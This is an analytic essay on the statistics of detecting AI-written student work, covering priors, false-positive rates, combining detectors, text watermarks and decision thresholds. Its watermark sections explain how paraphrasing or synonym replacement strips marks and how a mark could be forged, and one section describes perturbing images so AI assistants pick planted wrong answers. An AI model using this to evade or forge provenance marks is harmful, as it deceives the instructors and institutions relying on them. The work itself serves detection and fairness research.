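Turnitin's July 2026 figures are probably the best available starting point for a prior, because they count papers and cover a recent academic year. If the FPR is at most 1%, the prevalence formula implies that AI mostly wrote at least 18.6% of US higher-education submissions, and more if the detector misses many such papers. The minimum for the UK is 8.9%. Turnitin sells the detector, and these estimates depend on the FPR it claims.

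The share of submissions scoring above 80% has also risen fast, from 3% when Turnitin's first detector came out in April 2023 to about 15% since October 2025 (Turnitin, 2026). The detector changed in between, so some of the increase may come from better detection.

The probability that a flagged paper contains AI text depends heavily on how AI text is defined. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reports that about half of the US higher-education work contained "at least some" AI writing. An instructor can't take that 50% as the prior and combine it with a TPR measured on fully AI-written essays, because a lightly assisted essay is much less likely to trigger a flag.

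Some estimates of AI use come from surveying students instead of testing papers. In *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK. 94% said they had used AI in some way for assessed work, 25% had put AI text into an assignment after editing it, and 12% had put AI text in directly. *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026) cites a survey of 6,639 graduating students at UCLA, of whom 31% had used AI to draft responses to written assignments. In *Ahead of the Curve*, a California State University survey, 80% of students said they won't submit AI-generated work as their own, though this doesn't mean the other 20% do.

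The British survey asked what students had ever done, so its 12% isn't a rate per essay. If those students had each done it once in ten essays, the base rate would be 1.2%. Turnitin's UK figure is much higher, at 9.8% of submissions. To account for all of those, the 12% would have to use AI for about four-fifths of their work. It seems more likely that Turnitin also detects AI text that students had edited, that some students didn't admit to using AI, or that instructors tend to check assignments where AI use is common.

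A much larger survey questioned more than 95,000 students at 20 American research universities indirectly, to encourage honest answers. It found that at least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it. Igor Chirikov, the lead researcher, told Kapoor of UC Berkeley in an interview that the numbers were conservative, partly because students may not recognise forbidden uses as cheating. He also said the survey, whose data are from spring 2024, already felt like it was "from a past life".

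### Which group supplies the prior

The student with the 93 belongs to many groups: American undergraduates, students at one university, people taking this course, people answering this question. Each group has its own base rate, and statisticians call choosing among the groups the reference-class problem. The table combines the likelihood ratios from the bell-curve example with four base rates, three from above and the round 10%.

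| Prior | Where it could come from | Posterior, flag alone (ratio 75) | Posterior, score just over the threshold (ratio 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | the reading-response course with enforcement | 83% | 43% |
| 10% | UK submissions, roughly | 89% | 57% |
| 19% | US submissions | 95% | 74% |
| 42% | the same course a term earlier | 98% | 90% |

A narrow group is more relevant to the student but usually harder to measure. The 6% in the first row comes from three flagged responses. A national average uses millions of submissions, but it combines supervised with unsupervised work, and courses that forbid AI with courses that require it. The prior also depends on how students write. Turnitin's *Data shows a nearly 50% drop in near-total outsourcing of student writing* (2026) reports that drop among students who wrote in the company's own software, which lets instructors see the writing process.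 The courses that adopted the software may have differed in other ways, but an instructor who can watch drafts develop has reason to start with a lower prior than one who receives only finished files.

Chirikov and his colleagues found that 26% of daily AI users had used it to cheat, compared with 7% of monthly users. In the admissions study, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones in 2025. An institution could use such differences to refine its priors, but two students with identical essays and scores would then have different posteriors because of what other people had done. Using a single prior for each course and assignment avoids this but is somewhat less accurate.

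An instructor who tests only essays that sound like ChatGPT is right to expect a higher base rate of AI use among them, but the detector's false-positive rate is probably higher for these essays too. Raising the prior because of the style and then multiplying the prior odds by the detector's published likelihood ratio counts the style twice.

Since an instructor can't calculate which group is the right one, it's better to work out the posterior for a range of plausible priors than to report a single figure. If the posteriors run from 43% to 90%, the score isn't enough to establish who wrote the essay.

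### Doubt about the false-positive rate

A very low FPR would make the choice of prior much less important. At one false positive in 10,000, a flag can have a likelihood ratio of up to 10,000, which would raise a 10% prior to 99.9%. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for mathematical papers, uses thresholds set for a lower rate of 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

But the instructor can't be sure that the rate holds for this student. Suppose there is a 95% chance that it does, and a 5% chance that the student is someone whose honest essays the detector flags 20% of the time. The probability of a flag if the student wrote the essay is the average of the two rates:

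0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0101

A flag at the claimed rate of one in 10,000 is therefore only as strong as a flag at a 1% rate. The likelihood ratio is at most 99, and the posterior at a 10% base rate is back to 92%. Almost all of the 1% comes from the chance that the true rate is 20%, so the average would still be 1.0% even if the claimed rate were one in a million. Reducing that chance to 1% would lower the average to about 0.2%.

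Tests on many writers can reduce this doubt. If 5% of the 9,687 human documents in Desai and colleagues' test had come from writers with a 20% FPR, Pangram would have flagged about 97 of them instead of none, so such writers must be much rarer than that in the tested population. The remaining doubt is whether this student resembles that population. The *SnapJudge* thresholds, for instance, come partly from 20,000 scientific papers, which are weak evidence about first-year essays. For this reason, *IdeaLens* measures the FPR again on the human texts in every evaluation.

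If the student did write the essay, the flag also raises the probability that the detector misreads this student's style from 5% to 99%, because nearly all false flags fall on students whose style it misreads. The probability of a flag on the student's next honest essay is then about 20%, not one in 10,000.

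## Combining several papers, detectors and other evidence

Universities often test the same student's work many times. An instructor who sees a flag may also try a second detector, ask for drafts or talk to the student. Each result has its own likelihood ratio, but multiplying the ratios is correct only if the results are independent. If the cause of one false alarm also makes the next one more likely, multiplying overstates the evidence against the student.

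### Forty essays by one student

Suppose a degree involves 40 essays and the detector has a 1% false-positive rate (FPR). If its errors are independent, an honest student has a 33% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). To bring that down to 1%, the university could test each essay at a 0.025% FPR, but this would take at least 3,999 calibration texts and let more AI text through.

If false positives depend on a student's writing style, the detector flags fewer honest students but flags them repeatedly. The table compares two groups of 1,000 honest students who each write 40 essays. In the last column, the detector has a 20% FPR for 5% of students and never flags the others, so its average FPR is still 1%.

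| | Independent errors | Errors that follow style |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | 400 | 400 |
| Students with at least one | 331 | 50 |
| Students with at least two | 61 | 50 |
| Students with at least five | fewer than 1 | 46 |

If a detector's false positives depend on a student's writing style, nearly one honest student in 20 will have five flagged papers by the end of the degree. Such a record looks conclusive to anyone who assumes that errors on different papers are independent.

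The admissions essays from before ChatGPT suggest that real false flags tend to fall on the same applicants, though much less than in this example. According to Isley and colleagues, Pangram's looser rule flagged 11.9% of applicants in 2022. It would have flagged 13.2% if its errors had been independent and equally common per essay. By a rough calculation, one false flag made another on the same applicant's work about three times as likely, compared with 20 times in the example.

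### What a second flag adds

Now suppose that the detector catches 75% of AI text, and an instructor tests two essays by one student and gets two flags. With independent errors, the likelihood ratio would be 75 × 75, or about 5,600. If errors follow style as in the table, the calculation is different:

- Pr(two flags | the student wrote both) = 0.05 × 0.20² = 0.002
- Pr(two flags | AI wrote both) = 0.75² = 0.5625

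The likelihood ratio for two flags is about 280. The first flag still contributes a factor of 75, but the second and each later flag contribute only 3.75 (0.75/0.20), because the only honest students who get a first flag are those with a 20% FPR. If the prior probability that AI wrote both essays is 10%, the posterior is 97%, compared with 99.8% if the flags were independent.

This assumes that the instructor tested only two essays. Someone who picks two flagged essays out of 40 must also count the 38 that passed. Even if the errors are independent, 6% of honest students get at least two flags in 40 essays.

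### Two detectors on one essay

A second detector's flag on the same essay has the likelihood ratio

Pr(second flags | AI text that the first flagged) / Pr(second flags | human text that the first flagged)

The denominator can be much higher than the second detector's published FPR, because it covers only human texts that the first detector has already wrongly flagged. In Liang and colleagues' 2023 study, all seven detectors flagged the same 18 of 91 essays by non-native speakers. If their errors had been independent, at most about three essays would have been flagged by all seven. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, so they were partly repeating the same measurement.

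Detectors that work in different ways may make more independent errors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested an open classifier from Pangram and Binoculars, which uses token probabilities, on 1.77 million English web pages from 2019–2021, when almost any flag would have been false. The two detectors jointly flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. This may not hold for essays, because the open classifier's false positives clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates caused many of them.

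The two detectors tended to miss the same AI-written documents. Each caught about 72% of fully AI-written text in the RAID benchmark, and their misses had a correlation of 0.27. At that correlation, both detectors miss about 13% of AI documents, compared with about 8% if their misses were independent, so passing both is weaker evidence of human authorship than it seems.

The researchers left Pangram's commercial detector, Pangram 4, out of their main estimates because its misses overlapped even more with the open classifier's, and they wrote that adding it would "count the same evidence twice". But detectors can share many misses without sharing false positives, which matter more to an accused student. Pangram 4 flagged none of 1,593 older web pages that the open classifier had flagged, which puts a 95% upper bound of about 0.2% on its false-positive rate for such pages. It also caught 96%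 of the RAID texts that the open classifier had caught. If both figures applied to essays, a flag from Pangram 4 would still have a likelihood ratio of about 500 or more after a flag from the open classifier.

Nobody can yet measure this overlap well for the best current detectors. In tests by Desai and colleagues, leading language models had near-zero false-positive rates, so they made too few errors to show whether they misjudge the same human texts as Pangram does.

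When one detector flags a paper and another passes it, the pass has a likelihood ratio below 1, so it weakens the evidence that the paper is AI-written. A pass from a detector that rarely misses AI text can nearly cancel a flag from a weaker detector. Suppose the first detector's flag has a ratio of 75 and the two detectors' errors are independent. If the second detector also catches 75% of AI text at a 1% FPR, its pass has a ratio of about 0.25, which lowers the combined ratio to about 19. If it catches 97% at the same FPR, its pass lowers the combined ratio to about 2.3.

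Different percentages from two products don't necessarily conflict, because each product has its own scale. *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026) ran Grammarly's detector and ZeroGPT on students' work and got scores that differed by 26 points on average and by up to 80. The paper concluded that the tools were unreliable. That may be right, but the different scales could also explain some of the gap.

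The simplest way to deal with dependence is to treat a pair of detectors as one detector. An institution could decide in advance to act only when both flag a text, then run both on human-written texts and count the double flags. If there are none in 2,995 independent texts, the upper bound on the pair's FPR is 0.1%, however strongly the detectors' errors are related. An instructor who tries several products and keeps whichever one flags the essay is using a different rule, whose FPR can be as high as the sum of the products' separate FPRs. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) describes a way to combine several dependent scores while limiting the overall FPR. The method was designed to detect false statements by language models, but it starts from the same conformal p-values.

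### False accusations among all accusations

As the base-rate calculations showed, a 1% false-positive rate doesn't limit the share of accusations that are false. In a class of 100 honest students, a detector with that rate has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of them, and any flag would be false.

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of flags that are false, where a class with no flags counts as zero. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the standard way to keep it below a limit q. A tester ranks the p-values of all m essays from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k essays. The basic version requires the p-values to be independent or positively dependent in certain ways.

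With 100 essays and a limit of 5%, a single suspicious essay needs a p-value of at most 0.05%, which takes at least 1,999 calibration texts. If 20 essays look suspicious, the cut-off rises to 1%. An essay with a p-value of 0.4% would therefore not be flagged if it were the only suspicious one, but would be if seven others had p-values as low. The procedure in effect estimates the base rate from the class, so whether a student's essay is flagged depends partly on what other students did. The 5% limit is an average over all flagged essays, and those just inside the cut-off are more likely than the rest to be human.

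*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) uses a stricter standard for reviews that may carry a hidden watermark. It limits the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of even one false flag in the whole batch.

In *A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering*, Liu (2026) presents a method that controls an FDR without a calibration set of human texts. A language model rewrites each document, and the method compares the original with the rewrite, which serves as a control, or "knockoff". If AI wrote the original, the two should be interchangeable, so the difference in their scores is as likely to be negative as positive. Human originals tend to have positive differences. The threshold is the smallest positive c for which

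(number of differences ≤ −c, plus 1) / (number of differences ≥ c) ≤ q

Texts above a positive threshold, c, are classified as human. The number of texts on the negative side is an estimate of how many AI texts lie above c.

Liu motivates the method by noting that even a detector with a high AUROC can produce many false accusations across thousands of documents. But the guarantee covers the opposite error. The null hypothesis is that AI wrote the text, and a "discovery" is a text judged human, so q limits the share of AI texts among those that pass but not how many human texts fail.

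In Liu's results for GPT-3.5 Turbo text, with a target FDR (q) of 20%, the actual FDR was 17% for a score called L2D and 20% for a plain likelihood score, so both were near or below the target. But L2D passed only 83% of the human texts, and the likelihood score passed only 22%. Anyone who treated the remaining texts as AI-written would have falsely accused 17% of the human writers using L2D and 78% using the likelihood score.

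Swapping the two hypotheses wouldn't fix this, because a human text and its AI rewrite are not interchangeable. The symmetry is only approximate even for AI text, and Liu had to shift the scores using AI texts from other subject areas.

### References, drafts and conversation

Davis reports that a third of Washington State University's hearing-board cases about AI use in 2023–2025 ended in "not responsible" because the only evidence was a detector's output. Other evidence adds most to a detector's flag when it is much more common with AI-written work than with honest work, and when an honest student's writing style couldn't have caused both.

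**Invented references.** Language models often cite works that don't exist. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models on computer-science references and found that 14% to 95% were invalid, depending on the model. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), five models released that year and used without web search fabricated 35% of the references they were asked for.

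People also make mistakes in references. *GhostCite* checked 56,381 conference papers and found at least one invalid reference in an average of 0.89% of papers in 2020–2024 and 1.61% in 2025. If the earlier rate still applied in 2025, it would account for about 55% of that year's papers with invalid references. Some invalid references cited a real work under the wrong title, and one wrong title appeared in 16 papers, possibly because a website's "cite" button supplied it. A reference to a work that nobody can trace, by authors who don't seem to exist, is stronger evidence of AI use than a wrong title.

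Even then, the evidence is mainly about where the reference came from. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references and found that invented ones were spread thinly over many papers. They suggest that authors accept a few references from a model without checking them. A student who wrote every sentence but asked a chatbot for sources could hand in the same invented reference as one who had AI write the essay, so the reference does little to distinguish them.

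**Version history.** A record of how a document grew can show whether someone pasted it in all at once. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) used 1,447 recorded sessions in which 63 people wrote stories and essays with optional suggestions from GPT-3. They had no recordings of cheating, so they simulated 400 sessions in which a writer pastes in nearly the whole text and then edits it lightly. Their classifier misclassified only one real session as simulated. A simpler rule, which flags any session with a burst of more than 511 characters, caught 97% of the simulated sessions and flagged 1.7% of the real ones, for a likelihood ratio of 57.

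The ratio could be much lower for coursework. Davalos and Zhang point out that honest students may draft in another program, dictate, or paste in an instructor's template. If one honest student in ten pastes in a draft from elsewhere, a large paste has a likelihood ratio of at most 10. They conclude that flagging a large paste can start a conversation but "cannot substantiate an integrity finding".

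A gradual history can also help a student. The 93 from the start had a likelihood ratio of 39, giving a posterior of 81% at a 10% base rate. Suppose 90% of honest students can show a gradual history, and so can 20% of those who submit AI text, perhaps because they retyped it. Such a history would then lower the posterior to 49%. It wouldn't rule out lesser AI help, because the classifier often confused people who accepted few suggestions with people who accepted many.

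Version history has an advantage over a second detector because it records timing rather than word choice. An honest student whose prose resembles a model's has no obvious reason to paste more than other students do. Davalos and Zhang didn't compare their results with detector scores, so it is plausible but untested that version history and detector scores are independent evidence.

Running the detector on essays that the student wrote under supervision can show whether it tends to flag that student's style. In the example where 5% of writers have a 20% FPR and the rest have an FPR of zero, if the detector passes ten supervised essays by the student, the probability that the student is in the 5% falls to 0.6%. A flag on a new essay then has a likelihood ratio of about 670 instead of 75. If the detector flags even one of the ten, the student must be in the 5%, and the ratio falls to 3.75.

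The calculation works only if the supervised essays resemble what the student writes at home. If an instructor compares the styles by eye, a difference could also come from a tutor's help or a different kind of assignment.

An oral discussion produces new evidence instead of another reading of the same text. Schnell compares a detector to an interrogator who can't ask anything, because the essay is already finished. An instructor can ask the student why they chose an example, where a quotation came from, or what would follow if an assumption changed, and can base each question on the last answer.

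If 60% of students who submitted AI essays couldn't explain the argument, compared with 10% of honest students, a poor explanation would have a likelihood ratio of 6 and a good one 0.44. These rates are invented, and real ones would depend on the questions. Schnell notes that verbal fluency and time pressure also affect performance. Such factors could make errors in the oral explanation and the detector result dependent. A student working in a second language might write plain prose that a detector flags and then struggle to defend it aloud, so multiplying the two ratios would count the language difficulty twice. A good explanation isn't conclusive either, because a student can study an essay that AI wrote.

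### Human readers

Some people are very good at recognising AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) recruited five people who often used language models for writing and had them read 300 articles, half of them by humans. A majority vote of the five caught 149 of the 150 AI articles, including paraphrased and humanized ones, and flagged none of the human articles. The upper bound on the panel's FPR is therefore 2%, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of at least about 50.

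The experts were less reliable individually. Their FPRs ranged from 1.3% to 12%, and the likelihood ratios of their flags ranged from about 7 to 70. One expert flagged 30% of the human articles in one of the five rounds, and another detected none of the humanized articles by OpenAI's o1-pro. If the experts' false positives were independent, a majority vote would wrongly flag only about one human article in 890, but 150 human articles are too few to confirm a rate that low.

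Four other readers, who didn't use language models for writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones in the first round. A flag from one of them has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so it is almost no evidence of AI writing. Yet their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the experts. An instructor's certainty that an essay "sounds like ChatGPT" is therefore a poor indicator of whether the instructor can recognize AI text.

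Admissions staff did somewhat better than these non-experts. Isley and colleagues had five of them rate up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. Their ratings had an AUROC of 0.70 against GPTZero's classifications. When they rated an essay as more likely AI than human, GPTZero had also classed it as AI-written 68% of the time. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 2, which would raise a 10% prior to 19%. Nobody knew who had written the essays, so these figures measure agreement with GPTZero. GPTZero's errors could make the staff look less accurate than they were, while any features that misled both would make them look more accurate.

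Any human reader is likely to share some errors with a detector, because both judge the same words. The experts in Russell and colleagues' study relied heavily on formulaic structure and on vocabulary that models overuse, and a trained classifier can learn both cues. The reader and the detector may therefore both flag an honest student who writes that way.

A reader who already knows the detector's score adds even less evidence. On average, the five experts individually caught 87% of AI articles and flagged 5.6% of human ones, a likelihood ratio of about 16. Suppose a reader this accurate sees that a detector has flagged an essay, goes along with it half the time, and judges independently the other half. The reader then agrees with 93% of correct flags and 53% of false ones, so the ratio falls to 1.8. Going along with the detector even one time in ten would lower the ratio from about 16 to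 about 6. An instructor can get a more useful second opinion by giving the essay to an experienced colleague without mentioning the score, preferably mixed in with other students' work.

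## Watermarks and other marks with a calculable false-positive rate

The detectors in the previous sections need human texts to set their thresholds, and their false-positive rate (FPR) may be much higher for a student who writes unlike those texts. A watermark avoids this problem. It is a statistical pattern that a model's provider puts into the model's word choices using a secret key. Anyone with the key can calculate how often the pattern would appear by chance in text written without the key.

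The AI company Mistral explains the idea with coins in *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026). If someone uses a secret number to generate a series of heads and tails, the series looks like ordinary tosses to everyone else, but the person with the number can reproduce it. A fair coin would match 12 tosses in a row from that series only about once in 4,000 tries.

### Counting green tokens

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the founding example, the green-list watermark, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks a token, the program combines the preceding token with the key and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into green tokens (a fraction γ) and red tokens (the rest). A word that is green after "the" may therefore be red after "a". The program then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly, so the model picks them more often.

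To test a text of T tokens, the detector recreates each split and counts the green tokens, g. Someone who writes without the key picks a green token with probability γ each time, so the expected count is γT. The test statistic is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds it:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

For 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, the expected number of green tokens is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. An unmarked text has a 1% chance of containing at least 117 green tokens and about a 3 in 100,000 chance of containing at least 129, which corresponds to z > 4. Confirming such a low FPR for an ordinary detector would take nearly 100,000 human texts, none of them flagged.

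The calculation is also the same for every writer. A student working in a second language has the same chance of picking a green token as a law professor, because the key assigns the colours at random. The composite null therefore no longer makes it hard to protect every writer from false flags.

### What can break the calculation

The null hypothesis in this test is that the writer chose each word independently of the key. This can be false even when a person wrote the text honestly, and it can be true of AI text if the model doesn't use the watermark.

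Repeated phrases make the calculated FPR too low, because a pair of tokens has the same colour every time it appears. If a 200-token text consists of 100 different pairs that each appear twice, the detector has only 100 independent colours and counts each one twice. The chance of at least 117 green tokens rises from 1% to 4.4%, and the chance of at least 129 rises from about 3 in 100,000 to about 180 in 100,000. Counting each distinct pair once fixes this. A key can also happen to make a very common pair such as "of the" green in everyone's essays. The 1% is an average over the keys that the provider might have drawn, so it is still worth checking the finished detector on human texts.

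Quotations are harder to deal with. Suppose a student writes a 900-token essay that includes 150 tokens quoted from a chatbot, with proper attribution. If 70% of the quoted tokens are green, the whole essay has about a 38% chance of exceeding the threshold for a 1% FPR. A student who quotes a website may not know that the quotation is AI text. An instructor can remove quotations before testing, but only if the student has marked them.

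Trying many keys increases the FPR just as trying many detectors does. Mistral's system chooses one of several hidden sets of keys for each request, so its detector has to correct for all the sets it checks. When the null distribution can be calculated, this correction raises the threshold only slightly. In a green-list test of 900 tokens, testing 64 keys instead of one raises the threshold from 497 green tokens to 513 if the overall FPR stays at 0.1%. The same correction for a conformal test would require 63,999 human texts.

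Someone could also forge a mark. A study for the European Commission (2026) defines reliability to include how hard a mark is to learn and forge. A forger with enough marked text might work out which words the key favours in each context. But a student who wanted to incriminate a classmate wouldn't need to learn the key, because they could have the model rewrite the classmate's essay and pass off the result as the original. The calculated FPR doesn't cover either case.

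### Why some text carries a weak mark

A watermark can only influence a choice if the model has more than one reasonable option. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "Isaac Newton's *Principia*", where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Code and mathematics contain many such cases.

Suppose a green-list watermark makes the model pick a green token 70% of the time when it has a free choice. Forced tokens are green half the time, as in unmarked text. The table gives the resulting detection rates, assuming that tokens are independent.

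| Tokens with a free choice | Green tokens expected | Caught: 200 tokens, 1% FPR | Caught: 200 tokens, 3 in 100,000 FPR | Caught: 900 tokens, 3 in 100,000 FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | over 99.9% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| Half | 60% | 69% | 11% | 98% |
| A quarter | 55% | 18% | 0.4% | 15% |

A 900-token essay, about the length of the student's, can therefore support a very strict test if the model had enough freedom in choosing words. A short answer about a mathematical proof may be too brief and predictable for even a loose test.

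Rewriting weakens the mark in a similar way, because the replacement words are green only by chance. Changing a word also changes the context that the key uses for the words after it. If the key uses the four preceding tokens, replacing a quarter of the tokens at random leaves the mark intact on only about 24% of them. A longer context therefore makes a watermark more fragile, but it also makes the mark harder to learn and reduces the problem of repeated phrases.

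In OpenAI's tests of its own watermark, textGrain, on 400-token passages at a target FPR of 1%, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 66%. Replacing 25% cut it to 17%, according to Fan Xiaoli's report on the tests, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026). Jonas Geiping, who studies watermarks at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, told Search Engine Journal that paraphrasing doesn't always remove a watermark, and that removing one from a long document takes more than light editing.

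### SynthID-Text and newer watermarks

The green-list method changes the model's probabilities, which can affect text quality. Newer methods preserve the probabilities on average and change only the source of randomness. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, has the model draw several candidate tokens. Each candidate gets a pseudorandom score based on the key and the preceding words, and a knockout tournament favours candidates with high scores. The detector checks whether a text's tokens score higher than they would by chance.

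Google DeepMind tested SynthID-Text on part of Gemini's live traffic and found no significant difference in how often users gave watermarked and unwatermarked answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Google now uses SynthID to mark most of its AI-generated text, according to Information Age, and has released an open-source version, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic uses its own version of SynthID-Text for Claude.

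OpenAI released textGrain in October 2026. Its lead author gave Fan a simplified example in which a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average over all keys is still 50%. With any one key, the model can still choose either word, so it can give varied answers to the same question.

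This variety makes the mark harder to detect. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, analyse the test OpenAI proposed. The test converts each token into a score Y, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if the writer didn't use the key, and sums −log(1 − Y) over the text. For 200 unmarked tokens, the total averages 200 and exceeds about 234 only 1% of the time.

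To be detectable, textGrain provably needs more freedom in word choice than some older watermarks do. Suppose that in a text of n tokens, the probability left for words other than the most likely one shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3). At 1,000 tokens, that could mean the most likely word has a probability of about 99%. As such texts get longer, no test can detect the basic version of textGrain, even if nobody edits them, whereas an older watermark called Gumbel-max remains detectable. This result is a limit for very long texts and doesn't give a detection rate for an essay.

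On ordinary prose, textGrain does much better. In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reports that OpenAI's detector caught about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones at a 1% target FPR. The rate was substantially lower for mathematics. Mistral reports detecting its own watermark in 91–95% of 256-token responses at a target FPR of 0.1%, a higher rate than it found for SynthID-Text or textGrain at a similar loss of variety. These rates give Mistral's flags a likelihood ratio of over 900, but only for unedited text from a model that uses Mistral's watermark.

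### Who has to mark text, and who can check it

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated text identifiable by machine. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, the duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The code is voluntary and describes one way to meet the duty. According to the law firm Freshfields, its final version requires a watermark in free-form text of more than 200 tokens. That is about 150 words, so a one-paragraph answer may legitimately carry no mark.

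Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have agreed to the EU rules, but not all of them mark text everywhere. Anthropic marks text from supported models worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the supported models, from Claude Fable 5.2 back to several models from before August. The mark may be unreliable on some of the older models if a developer changes the sampling settings.

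OpenAI announced in October that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU within weeks, but not elsewhere by default. Developers who use its models through the API can turn the watermark on in any country. Text that an American student generated with ChatGPT in the ordinary way would therefore probably have no watermark, while text from Claude Fable 5.2 would have one. A student could also run an open-weight model with no watermark.

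Each detector also recognises only its own provider's mark. If Claude wrote a third of the AI-written essays in a class, a perfect Claude detector has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 33% across all the AI-written essays. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a student didn't use AI.

Instructors also can't run these tests without being granted access. OpenAI approves researchers and expert organisations case by case. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, and educational organisations are among those that can apply. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code of practice restricts watermark detection in free-form text to specialists because the method is less reliable than others. Restricting access also makes evasion harder, since a student with a public detector could keep editing an essay until the mark disappeared.

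### What a detected mark is evidence of

A mark is evidence that a model chose some of the words. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. When Claude translates a student's own essay, it chooses every word of the translation, so the result can carry as strong a mark as an essay Claude wrote from scratch. When it does, the likelihood ratio between translation and writing from scratch is about 1.

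Proofreading usually leaves a weaker watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that text may trigger the detector even if Claude only proofread it. But Anthropic explains that a light proofread changes few words, so the corrections may be too few to detect. A student who takes only the argument from Claude and writes it in their own words leaves no watermark.

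As with other detectors, permitted help can cause flags that the calculated false-positive rate doesn't include. If 1% of rule-abiding students hand in text with a detectable mark because they used a permitted translation or quoted a chatbot, the test flags about 1% of all rule-abiding students, even if chance matches occur only three times in 100,000.

### Exercises that reveal copying

Instructors who can't put a watermark into a chatbot can put one into an exercise instead. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) do this with multiple-choice questions that include a picture. For each question, they randomly pick one wrong answer as a secret target, then alter the picture's pixels slightly so that AI assistants tend to choose it. They try to keep the question the same for students. A student who copies an assistant's answers throughout the exercise will repeat these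 planned mistakes.

On average, the altered pictures steered an assistant to the target on only 2–8% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, depending on the collection. But a question that steered an assistant to the target once usually did so repeatedly. Braun and colleagues asked the assistants each selected question 30 times, then assembled an exercise of 20 questions aimed at Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

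The detector adds up the log-likelihood ratios for each question. If an assistant would choose the target 90% of the time and a genuine student 10% of the time, a match multiplies the odds of copying by 9 and a non-match divides them by 9. Over the full exercise, the test would catch at least 95% of students who copied everything from one of the three assistants, and flag fewer than 8 in 10,000 genuine students. If 1% of students copy in this way, the probability that a flagged student did so is at least 93%.

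The 8 in 10,000 figure depends on assumptions about people, unlike a watermark's FPR. Five researchers estimated how often genuine students would choose each target, and the calculation used the highest estimate for each question. When Braun and colleagues instead assumed that students would choose each target half the time, the bound on the FPR rose to about 2%, and the posterior at a 1% prior fell to 32%.

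These estimates are still needed when the targets are chosen at random. A student who gets a four-option question wrong would match a random target a third of the time on average, however tempting one of the wrong answers is. But the exercise keeps only the questions on which assistants chose the target, and the altered pictures may work best when the target is already tempting. Students who answer those questions wrong might therefore choose the target more than a third of the time.

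The exercise can also fail when students use a different assistant. It worked nearly as well for Gemini 3 Flash, which Braun and colleagues hadn't designed it for, but keeping the 95% detection rate for GPT-5.4 would mean flagging about 26% of genuine students. The calculation also assumes that a student's answers are independent of one another once we know whether the student copied, so a misconception that causes several wrong answers could raise the FPR. The method isn't meant to catch students who use an assistant for only a few questions, or who check and correct its answers.

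## How sure an institution must be before it acts

An instructor who concludes that AI probably wrote an essay still has to decide what to do about it. That decision depends on how much harm a false accusation or a missed case would cause, and nothing about the detector determines that harm.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that a student broke the rules. If the institution acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, at a cost of C_FP (for a false positive). If it does nothing, it makes a mistake with probability p, at a cost of C_FN (for a false negative). Acting has the lower expected cost when

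(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold for p depends only on how bad a wrong accusation is relative to a missed case. If the two are equally bad, the institution should act whenever p is above 50%. If a wrong accusation is ten times as bad, p has to exceed 10/11, or about 91%, and if it is 100 times as bad, p has to exceed about 99%.

An institution's threshold also implies how it weighs wrong penalties against missed cases. A university that penalises students once the probability that they used AI reaches 60% is treating a wrong penalty as only 1.5 times as bad as a missed case, whether or not anyone there would defend that figure.

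Nobody has measured the harm of false accusations and the harm of missed cases on the same scale, but there is some evidence about each. University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a survey at two Australian universities on the emotional effects of formal investigations. University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) describes a blind test in which Scarfe and colleagues submitted entirely AI-written answers to five take-home exams at a British university. Markers missed 94% of them, and the AI answers outscored real students' work by half a grade boundary on average. Missed cases therefore harm honest students who compete for the same grades and anyone who relies on the degree.

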